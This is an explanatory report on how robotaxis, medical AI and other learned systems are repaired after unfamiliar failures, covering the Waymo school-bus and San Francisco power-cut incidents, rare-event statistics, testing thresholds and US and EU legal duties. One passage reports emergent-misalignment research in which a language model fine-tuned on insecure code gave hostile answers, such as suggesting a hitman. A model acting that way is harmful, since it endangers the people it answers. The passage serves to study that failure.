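At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered, but nobody was hit.

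The car had behaved correctly until an agent advised it. Waymo had finished installing its school-bus repair two months earlier, but the repair could not correct an agent's mistake. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, since the stop arms were out the whole time. The passing traffic may have misled the agent, or the agent may have answered too quickly from too little information, as Bainbridge's account would predict.

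Seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026) that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The assurance is also hard to keep because a car requests advice when its software is uncertain about the scene, and that uncertainty gives it weak grounds for overruling the answer.

A safer design could require a second agent to confirm a "No" but not a "Yes", because wrongly passing a bus could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily wastes a minute. If each agent wrongly said "No" in 1% of cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.01%. The benefit would be smaller if both agents saw the same poor picture.

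### How much help the cars get

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. To keep the same ratio for the 4,488 vehicles that Rivers reports for November, Waymo would need about 105. The agents answer requests as they arrive rather than monitoring particular cars.

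All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles receive help, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average. The true figure is probably much lower, because agents also need time between requests.

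In November 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, disclosed that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. It had about one remote human agent for every 15 to 20 cars, and agents answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds.

Critics have paid more attention to network delays. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, who make up half of its remote staff. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A quarter of a second makes little difference when a car is stationary, and the car may have to wait much longer for an agent to become free.

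The best evidence that handing decisions to a person improves results comes from medicine. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC, a program that decides for each mammogram whether to rely on an AI model's reading or leave the scan to doctors. On past British screening records, it cut false alarms by 25% compared with the usual clinical procedure, without missing more cancers. But CoDoC was trained on cases with known outcomes to decide when to hand over, so the result doesn't show that it would hand over correctly on a new kind of case.

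### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes sends a human agent a request to confirm that it may proceed, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment.

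According to the timeline Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or return them to their depots.

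Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently counting stops as vehicles. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. This is some evidence that remote help worked, though Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark traffic lights and that it can't be certain the cars always needed help. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so most crossings cannot have involved a long stop.

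According to SFCTA, Waymo cars that stopped delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

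Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The company reacted late, but the software also contributed, because it determined how often the cars requested confirmation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disrupted mobile networks. Waymo blamed the backlog of requests, not lost connections, but a single event could both increase the cars' need for help and cut them off from it.

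### Why average demand is a poor guide

To use invented numbers, suppose that each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time. On average, 30 cars need one at any moment. If the cars need help independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 5.4, so 70 agents would almost always be enough.

In a power cut, many cars need help for the same reason. If ρ is the correlation between any two cars' need for help, the standard deviation is

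√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where n is the number of cars and p is the share of time each needs help. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 5.4 to about 67, while the average stays at 30. A manager who looked only at average demand could not tell the two situations apart.

Novel events are especially likely to cause such surges. A badly parked van usually holds up one car at a time, but a flood or a power cut affects a whole district, and because the cars run identical software, they all send operators the same question.

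Delays then build up quickly. If 100 requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer 80, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait two and a half minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some stationary robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. He speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of agents alone.

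### Spare capacity

David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, gave a general account of such breakdowns in his 2018 paper *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility*. Every system can handle only a limited range of events, and sooner or later something falls outside that range. People can often extend it, for example by calling in colleagues, postponing less urgent work or improvising a new procedure. Woods calls this ability *graceful extensibility*. A system without it is *brittle* and fails suddenly at its limits.

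Stretching a system uses up spare staff, time and equipment. As these run out, the system can appear to cope with rising demand until it suddenly falls behind, so its managers have to add more before the reserve is gone. Woods also warns that organisations under pressure tend to turn every improvement into more output, which leaves less in reserve. For example, when a new tablet made it easier to record events, Uber removed the second operator so that it could run more test cars.

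The events in San Francisco fit the account well. Waymo's cars coped with the dark traffic lights for hours, and the company suspended its service only after the agents had fallen behind. However, Woods's theory doesn't specify how many agents Waymo should keep in reserve, and agents who are idle on most days cost money.

Waymo's main repairs reduce demand for agents or warn of a surge earlier. The company can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representative could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED. City supervisor Myrna Melgar called the company's support adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

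The changes did not prevent another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered for the city's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The traffic lights did not cause this stoppage, and it is unclear whether a shortage of agents contributed.

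Companies can also change what a car does while it waits. Smith argues that the car should keep moving safely or reach a safe place, rather than pause in a traffic lane where a human driver would not pause. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for systems that are simple and cheap to shut down. A robotaxi can stop easily, but stopping at a dark intersection may hold up an ambulance.

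## Can repairs catch up with the supply of new events?

After a failure, the people responsible for a system can change its software, the conditions it runs in or the work of the people around it. These repairs differ widely in cost and speed. The speeds in the table are rough.

| Repair | Speed | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | Hours or days | Lost service | Someone must predict where the hazard will be |
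| Add a rule | Days or weeks | Engineering, and testing against the other rules | Covers only the cases the rule describes |
| Retrain on the new cases | Weeks or longer | Examples, computing and full retesting | Can change behaviour elsewhere |
| Change a human procedure | Days to months | Wages, for as long as the procedure lasts | People get tired and make mistakes |
| Withdraw the system | Minutes or hours | Everything useful the system did | The fault remains |

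Waymo restricted its cars the same day one drove into a flood, but it finished installing the school-bus hotfix 18 days after deciding on it. Uber went back to two people per test car, and the Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. A quick repair can also give engineers time to make a slower one, as when Waymo kept its cars off freeways while engineers worked on the software.

Most of these repairs come after somebody has seen the event, so how much they can reduce failures depends on how often entirely new kinds of events occur.

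### Estimating what nobody has seen

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Sort n past events into kinds, and let Φ₁ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is

Φ₁/n.

If 10,000 events include 300 one-off kinds, the chance is 300/10,000, or 3%.

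This is because 300 of the 10,000 events in the record are the only ones of their kind, so each of those would have been new if it had come last. Any event was equally likely to come last, so the last one had a 3% chance of being new. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a limit on the estimate's bias, which is about 0.02 percentage points for 10,000 events.

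The estimate is less reliable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered one question 15 times. The answers fell into six groups, three of which contained only one answer, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%. That was close to the 21% the researchers had assumed to be the true figure, but one more single-answer group would have raised the estimate to 27%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%.

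A related formula predicts how many new kinds will arrive. If Φ₂ kinds occurred twice, Φ₃ three times and so on, another tn events should bring about

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

new kinds. Suppose that 100 kinds in the first example occurred twice and 50 three times. The next 1,000 events (t = 0.1) should then bring about 30 − 1 + 0.05, or 29, new kinds. The formula can become unstable when t is greater than 1, so one year's log is a poor basis for forecasting the next ten.

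*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) applies the Good-Turing estimate to software that has passed all its tests. If 10,000 random tests produced no failures and 300 behaviours that each appeared only once, the chance that the next test exposes a failure is at most about 3%, because a first failure would itself be a new kind of behaviour. This bound covers only failures that the testers can recognise.

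These calculations assume that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. Events are not independent when seven identical cars drive into coned-off lanes on the same day, and conditions change when a company moves into a new city or a new type of scooter goes on sale. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort events, ranging from zero if they label everything "obstacle" to 100% if they treat every event as its own kind.

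Something new can still happen when the estimate is zero. The Good-Turing estimate can be close in absolute terms and still badly wrong as a proportion of a very small risk, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids this for every possible distribution. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, so a 3% chance of something new might only be a 3% chance of something harmless, such as an odd-looking van.

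### The heavy-tail argument

Suppose that half of a system's failures come from ten kinds of event, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that are all equally rare. Ten repairs, one for each common kind, halve the failure rate. The next 500 repairs remove only 1% of the remaining failures. Each of the first ten repairs removes 5% of the original failures, while each later one removes 0.001%, which is 5,000 times less. Halving the rate again would take 25,000 repairs.

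A distribution has a *heavy tail* when many rare kinds of event together account for a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) argues that repeated driving, failing and fixing may never make driverless cars safe enough. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each car drives a billion miles in testing, and engineers fix every kind of surprise they see.

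| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Seen during testing | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Average miles between surprises afterwards | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million |

Each car has about 1,000 surprises during testing, so their failure rates look the same. The Good-Turing method would distinguish them, because it estimates the chance that the next surprise is new from the share of surprises that occurred only once. The first car's log would probably contain no such one-offs. In the second car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be one-offs, so the estimated chance is 99%. A company with a full record of its failures could check which case is closer to its own, but outsiders have too few recall filings to do the same.

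Koopman's numbers are illustrations, and in 2018 he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one slide. He has since become more confident. He argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies have found too many unusual cases to train on them all, and that an acceptable level of risk is easily a decade away, if it is possible. In his view, companies already use remote assistants to handle cases their systems can't.

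He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says every driving mistake without an equipment fault is an edge case by definition. This definition does not separate new events from familiar ones that a system starts to mishandle, a difference that matters for repair. For example, Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software release, although the buses had not changed. Most of the best-documented robotaxi failures are repeats of known kinds, so making repairs last seems to be the more urgent problem at present.

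The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* generalizes the argument. For a system of 100 parts in which any six can interact to cause a failure, the essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. (There are fewer distinct sets of six, about 1.2 billion, but still far too many to fix one at a time.) One reply is that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. Another is that a product only has to keep its failure rate acceptably low, and large technology companies earn fortunes from buggy software. The essay's author accepts this for those companies' software but points out that its bugs seldom kill anyone.

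### Repairs that cause new failures

A repair can also cause new failures, because a model that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made pictures of cars in which the background and an object beside the car each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Many existing methods for reducing reliance on one of these cues increased reliance on the other. A network that stops using the background can still be right 95% of the time by using the object.

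The researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the middle. When they put similar writing on all the test pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, but its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4% because it mistook other things for cartons. They then tested a network trained on pictures repainted in different artistic styles, which was meant to reduce its reliance on texture. The writing raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, so by that measure a repair for one shortcut had increased reliance on another. But its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, less than the ordinary network's 26.7, though it was also less accurate to begin with.

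Li and colleagues' own method trains against several shortcuts at once and avoids this trade-off in their tests, but engineers have to know what the shortcuts are.

Retraining can also break cases that used to work, and not only through forgetting. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks with almost equal accuracy disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures on average. If a company replaced one network with the other, up to 8% of the pictures could go from right to wrong while another 8% went from wrong to right, leaving the average score unchanged.

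In language models, the side effects can reach unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code written in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training.

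The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. The experiment shows that a test limited to the retrained task can miss a large change in behaviour. It doesn't show that ordinary retraining causes such changes, because no sensible company would train a model this way to repair it.

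Later studies differ on the cause and strength of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a part of the model's internal representation that existed before the retraining and reflects the kind of character the model is imitating. Blocking this part during retraining cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier papers had suggested. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but largely because the responses in the training sets differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that different kinds of bad training data cause different kinds of misconduct, so a single test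 is unlikely to catch them all.

### How repairs could get ahead

The heavy-tail arithmetic assumes that each repair removes one kind of event. If each of the 500 later repairs covered ten kinds, they would remove 10% of the remaining failures instead of 1%. If each covered 100 different kinds, they would remove all the remaining failures. Whether repairs can catch up therefore depends mainly on how many kinds of event each one covers.

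Some repairs generalise well. In the CoinRun game, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to look for it away from its usual place. Engineers can also add a *guard*, a separate and usually simpler program that blocks dangerous actions whatever caused them. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in most of the company's simulations of the Tempe crash, without correcting how Uber's software labelled pedestrians.

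Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend building systems around such guards, because they think nobody can yet understand a learned component well enough to rule out its faults. They acknowledge that a guard on a car usually needs machine learning to see other vehicles. It may then miss the same things as the software it guards.

Engineers can also simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen on 268 storms in southeast Texas. Given a storm's first hours of rain, StormGen generates the rest of the storm to a specified length and severity. The paper compared a set of generated storms with the most severe 2% of real storms in a reference set. The generated set included close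 matches for 45% of these severe storms, compared with 3% for an older method that moves past storms to new locations and 33% for an equally large set of real storms. The difference between StormGen and the set of real storms could be due to chance.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey. Given one hour of Harvey's rainfall, StormGen produced storms with a similar course and similar extreme totals. This is encouraging after FourCastNet's failure with the strongest cyclones. But the researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, while a forecaster has to work out that one is coming.

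Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the weather that would turn real hurricanes into disasters. In their simulation, Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which actually went north to Canada, turned towards the east coast of the United States and became stronger than Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They suggest using such storms as training data. However, their method can't give a storm's probability, and none of 1,000 simulations with random changes of the same average size came close to this result. A model trained on many invented disasters might therefore predict disasters too often, unless its developers correct for how rare such disasters are.

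Weather simulators benefit from well-understood physics. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reviewed programs that generate driving test scenes and found that no automated method modelled the real world completely. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes using generative AI to turn rare driving failures into targeted training. Koopman expects generated examples to help with unusual combinations of ordinary things, but not to be enough.

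Broader training reduces the number of repairs a system needs. In Li and colleagues' test, the writing raised accuracy on cartons by 8 to 18 points in models trained on one billion pictures or more, compared with 40 points in the ordinary ResNet-50. All of the models still relied on the shortcut, and at least one of the huge training sets also contained cartons with writing.

Cars in a fleet pool their experience, so the fleet encounters rare events sooner than a single car would. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year. In their combined 200 million miles, they would encounter an event that happens once in 100 million miles about twice a year, but they would encounter one that happens once in 100 billion miles only about once in 500 years. A larger fleet also has more accidents unless its failure rate per mile falls as fast as its mileage grows.

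### When is a repair finished?

Passing the case that failed is only the start. A reasonable test has four steps.

1. Engineers run the old software on a reconstruction of the failure to confirm that it still fails, then run the new software.
2. They try variations that nobody used to develop the repair. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn against training a system on the data meant to check its safety.
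3. They rerun cases that used to work and compare the results one by one, because an average can hide new failures. For a language model, they include unrelated subjects.
4. They release the repair to a small part of the fleet and look for near misses as well as accidents.

The number of failure-free uses needed depends on the claim. If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, so

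n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs during the test, these totals rise to about 4,700 and 4.7 million. Koopman similarly recommends testing vehicles for 3 to 10 times the intended distance between accidents. If the target is one critical accident per 100 million miles, 10 times that distance is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

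Only uses that involve the repaired situation can test a repair. Checking that a school-bus repair fails less than once in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters with stopped buses, and miles on empty roads can't replace them. Time without a failure can be just as misleading. Waymo's filings list no entries into closed freeway lanes for more than three months after the June repair, but then they resumed.

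Engineers can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on dangerous situations, an approach that the certification company DNV discusses in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the software fails in 1% of those cases, or one trip in a million overall. Finding ten failures would take about 10 million ordinary trips, but only about 1,000 simulated braking tests. This works only for dangers that engineers have identified and whose frequency they know. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly for other dangers.

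Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the most critical conventional systems must typically fail less than once in a billion uses, which would take 3 billion failure-free tests to show. A guard makes this target more practical. If the learned component fails once in 1,000 uses and the guard misses one in a million of those failures, the combination fails once in a billion uses. Engineers could support the two figures separately with about 3,000 and 3 million tests. But the guard's tests must use cases in which the learned component fails, because the same conditions, such as fog, may cause both to fail.

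Strictly speaking, each new software version restarts the count. Koopman and Wagner judge that repeating full-scale road tests before every update would probably be unaffordable, so they propose releasing a system on reasonable evidence and watching closely for near misses. If near misses are 100 times as common as crashes, the evidence builds up about 100 times as fast. The company then has to check that the repair has also made crashes rarer, and has not just removed the near misses that served as warnings.

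## Who must repair the system under the law?

Whether anyone has to repair a faulty AI system depends mostly on what the system is part of. American law requires a carmaker to fix a safety defect at its own expense, but no federal statute places a similar duty on language model developers. Repair laws rarely distinguish a failure on an unfamiliar input from an ordinary bug. A company's duties usually depend on whether its product is unsafe, and the novelty of the event matters mainly when someone sues.

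### American vehicles

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. After giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, NHTSA can also decide this itself and order a remedy. The statute counts poor performance as a defect, so the duty extends to driving software.

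NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the regulation known as Part 573, requires the manufacturer to file a report within five working days of the decision that a defect affects safety, regardless of when the first accident happened. In the Phoenix case, Waymo's Safety Board made that decision 58 days after the collisions and 26 days after the company had finished updating its cars.

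In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court held that a manufacturer does not escape its duties by declining to reach a conclusion about safety. NHTSA also prompts companies directly. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defects office whether it had a software fix for its school-bus problem and planned to file a recall for it. The request came a week after Waymo finished installing the update, and Waymo filed a recall the following month.

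The manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price less depreciation, at no charge to the owner. If it chooses repair but doesn't fix the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, the U.S. Code requires a replacement or a refund. The law presumes that a repair has taken too long if it isn't done within 60 days of the owner bringing the vehicle in, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

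These remedies protect car buyers. Waymo owns its fleet, so any refund would go back to the company. NHTSA's powers matter more for robotaxis. The agency can hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has reasonably met its duty to remedy a defect, and order specific action if the manufacturer has not. Fines for a related series of violations can exceed $100 million. The school-bus recall query has not reached that stage.

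Waymo's ownership of its cars also raises doubt about whether Part 573 covers them. The regulation applies to vehicles and equipment "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", and a company that keeps every car could argue that none has left its control. Waymo files reports anyway, and NHTSA handles them as recalls under federal law. NHTSA expects eight quarterly progress reports after each recall, followed by three annual reports.

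Other limits will matter more when people buy their own self-driving cars. The duty to repair a car for free ends 15 years after its first sale, even if its software is still driving it. The duty continues if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Under the U.S. Code's *Recall obligations and bankruptcy of a manufacturer*, it becomes a priority claim by the government against the company's remaining assets.

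### Permits in California

A federal recall requires a company to repair its cars, but it doesn't usually take them off the road in the meantime. A state that issues permits for driverless cars can take them off the road.

When Cruise's robotaxis began blocking emergency vehicles in 2023, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can order partial restrictions. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists possible limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. Waymo's freeway ban was a restriction of this kind.

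The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, normally require 30 days' notice of a restriction, but the DMV can act immediately against an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force while the company waits. To have it lifted, the company must satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem. Under federal law, by contrast, NHTSA must establish that a defect exists before it can order a recall.

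A California permit also comes with a continuing duty to repair. The manufacturer must certify that it will update its software as necessary to improve safety and will keep its maps current. If somebody else owns the car, the manufacturer must prevent it from driving itself on public roads until the owner has installed the available updates.

Enforcement of traffic law is weaker. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

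The DMV may immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. Federal law defines an open recall as one that the manufacturer has announced but not yet remedied. If the DMV uses the same definition, a company risks suspension when it gives notice of a danger before it has a remedy, as Waymo did with flooded roads. A company could avoid this risk by repairing its cars before reporting the defect. The DMV doesn't have to use this power, but it could still give companies a reason to delay the decision that starts the federal deadline.

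### Medical devices and advance approval

Makers of medical AI may need permission before releasing a repair. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can be such a change, so a faulty version may stay in use while the maker prepares an application and the FDA considers it.

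In 2022, Congress created a way to shorten this process. A maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* describing the changes it expects to make to a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan describe each change, give a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks.

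In a hypothetical plan for software that warns of sepsis in adult hospital patients, the maker expects to retrain the model every six months on recent records. The maker may release a new version only if, on records not used in training, it catches at least 80% of sepsis cases and raises alerts for no more than 10% of other patients.

| Proposed change | Could the plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
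| Retrain on recent adult patients | Yes | The change is specific and testable |
| Accept results from another make of blood analyser | Yes, if the plan describes the analyser and the test | The device does the same job |
| Predict sepsis in children | Generally no | The FDA authorised it for adults |
| Recommend an antibiotic | No | This is a new intended use |
| Make whatever changes a future emergency requires | No | Nobody can assess an unspecified change |

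Suppose a pandemic changes the hospital's patients. The old version now catches only 70% of sepsis cases and raises alerts for 20% of other patients. The maker retrains it, and the new version catches 88% of cases and raises alerts for 13% of other patients. Both figures are better, but the maker can't release the new version under the plan because 13% is above the limit. The maker could adjust the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, which would lose some of the extra detections, or apply to the FDA in the usual way. A plan therefore works best for changes the maker can foresee, such as gradual changes in the patient population.

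An authorised plan allows the maker to update its device but does not generally require it to. Other rules put pressure on makers to repair their devices. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days. If a maker corrects a device to reduce a risk to health, it must report the correction within 10 working days of starting it. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm, and in some circumstances it can order the maker to repair the device, replace it or give a refund.

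Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they don't have to repair the device. They have 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. The Michigan hospital could switch off its sepsis alerts, but only the supplier could have released a corrected model to every hospital that used it.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

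The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on the *provider* and some on deployers. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The articles discussed here apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Article 15 comes closest to a rule about unfamiliar events. Providers must make their systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They can use backups or fail-safe plans, for example. The article sets no numerical standard, so a provider might comply and still supply a system that fails on an event it had not considered.

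Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

Article 72 requires the provider to look for such problems by collecting and analysing data about the system's performance throughout its life. Some of this data has to come from deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

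Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty applies only after actual harm or a breach of fundamental rights, whereas an American carmaker must report a safety defect even if it has hurt nobody. A near miss isn't a serious incident, but the provider may still have to act under Article 20.

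Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a company updates every copy overnight and deletes the old version, investigators may never be able to reproduce the failure. Keeping a working copy of the old software and its logs would let the company repair the system quickly with less risk to the investigation.

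A deployer can also become responsible for repairs. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. An employer that buys a hiring model and retrains it on its own records might take over the duty to correct it. Changes planned by the original provider and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications, which gives European providers something similar to the FDA's change control plans.

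Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the regulation postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 15, 20, 25 and 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under many of the EU's product-safety laws.

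Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, whose general start date was 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. On the most natural reading, providers therefore have no high-risk systems to monitor or report on until those rules apply. After that, a provider that breaks its duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

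These articles largely do not cover robotaxis. The EU regulates them through its vehicle-approval law, which requires manufacturers to immediately correct, withdraw or recall vehicles that do not conform to the rules.

### Paying for a missing update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) concerns compensation rather than repair. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

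An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. This could help someone injured by a neural network whose error even its developers have trouble explaining.

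A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from the lack of an update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a company sells a self-driving car in 2027, and in 2028 a city introduces a new kind of barrier that the car can't recognise. The company could send an update but doesn't, and the car hits a barrier and injures its passenger. The company can't defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it was sold.

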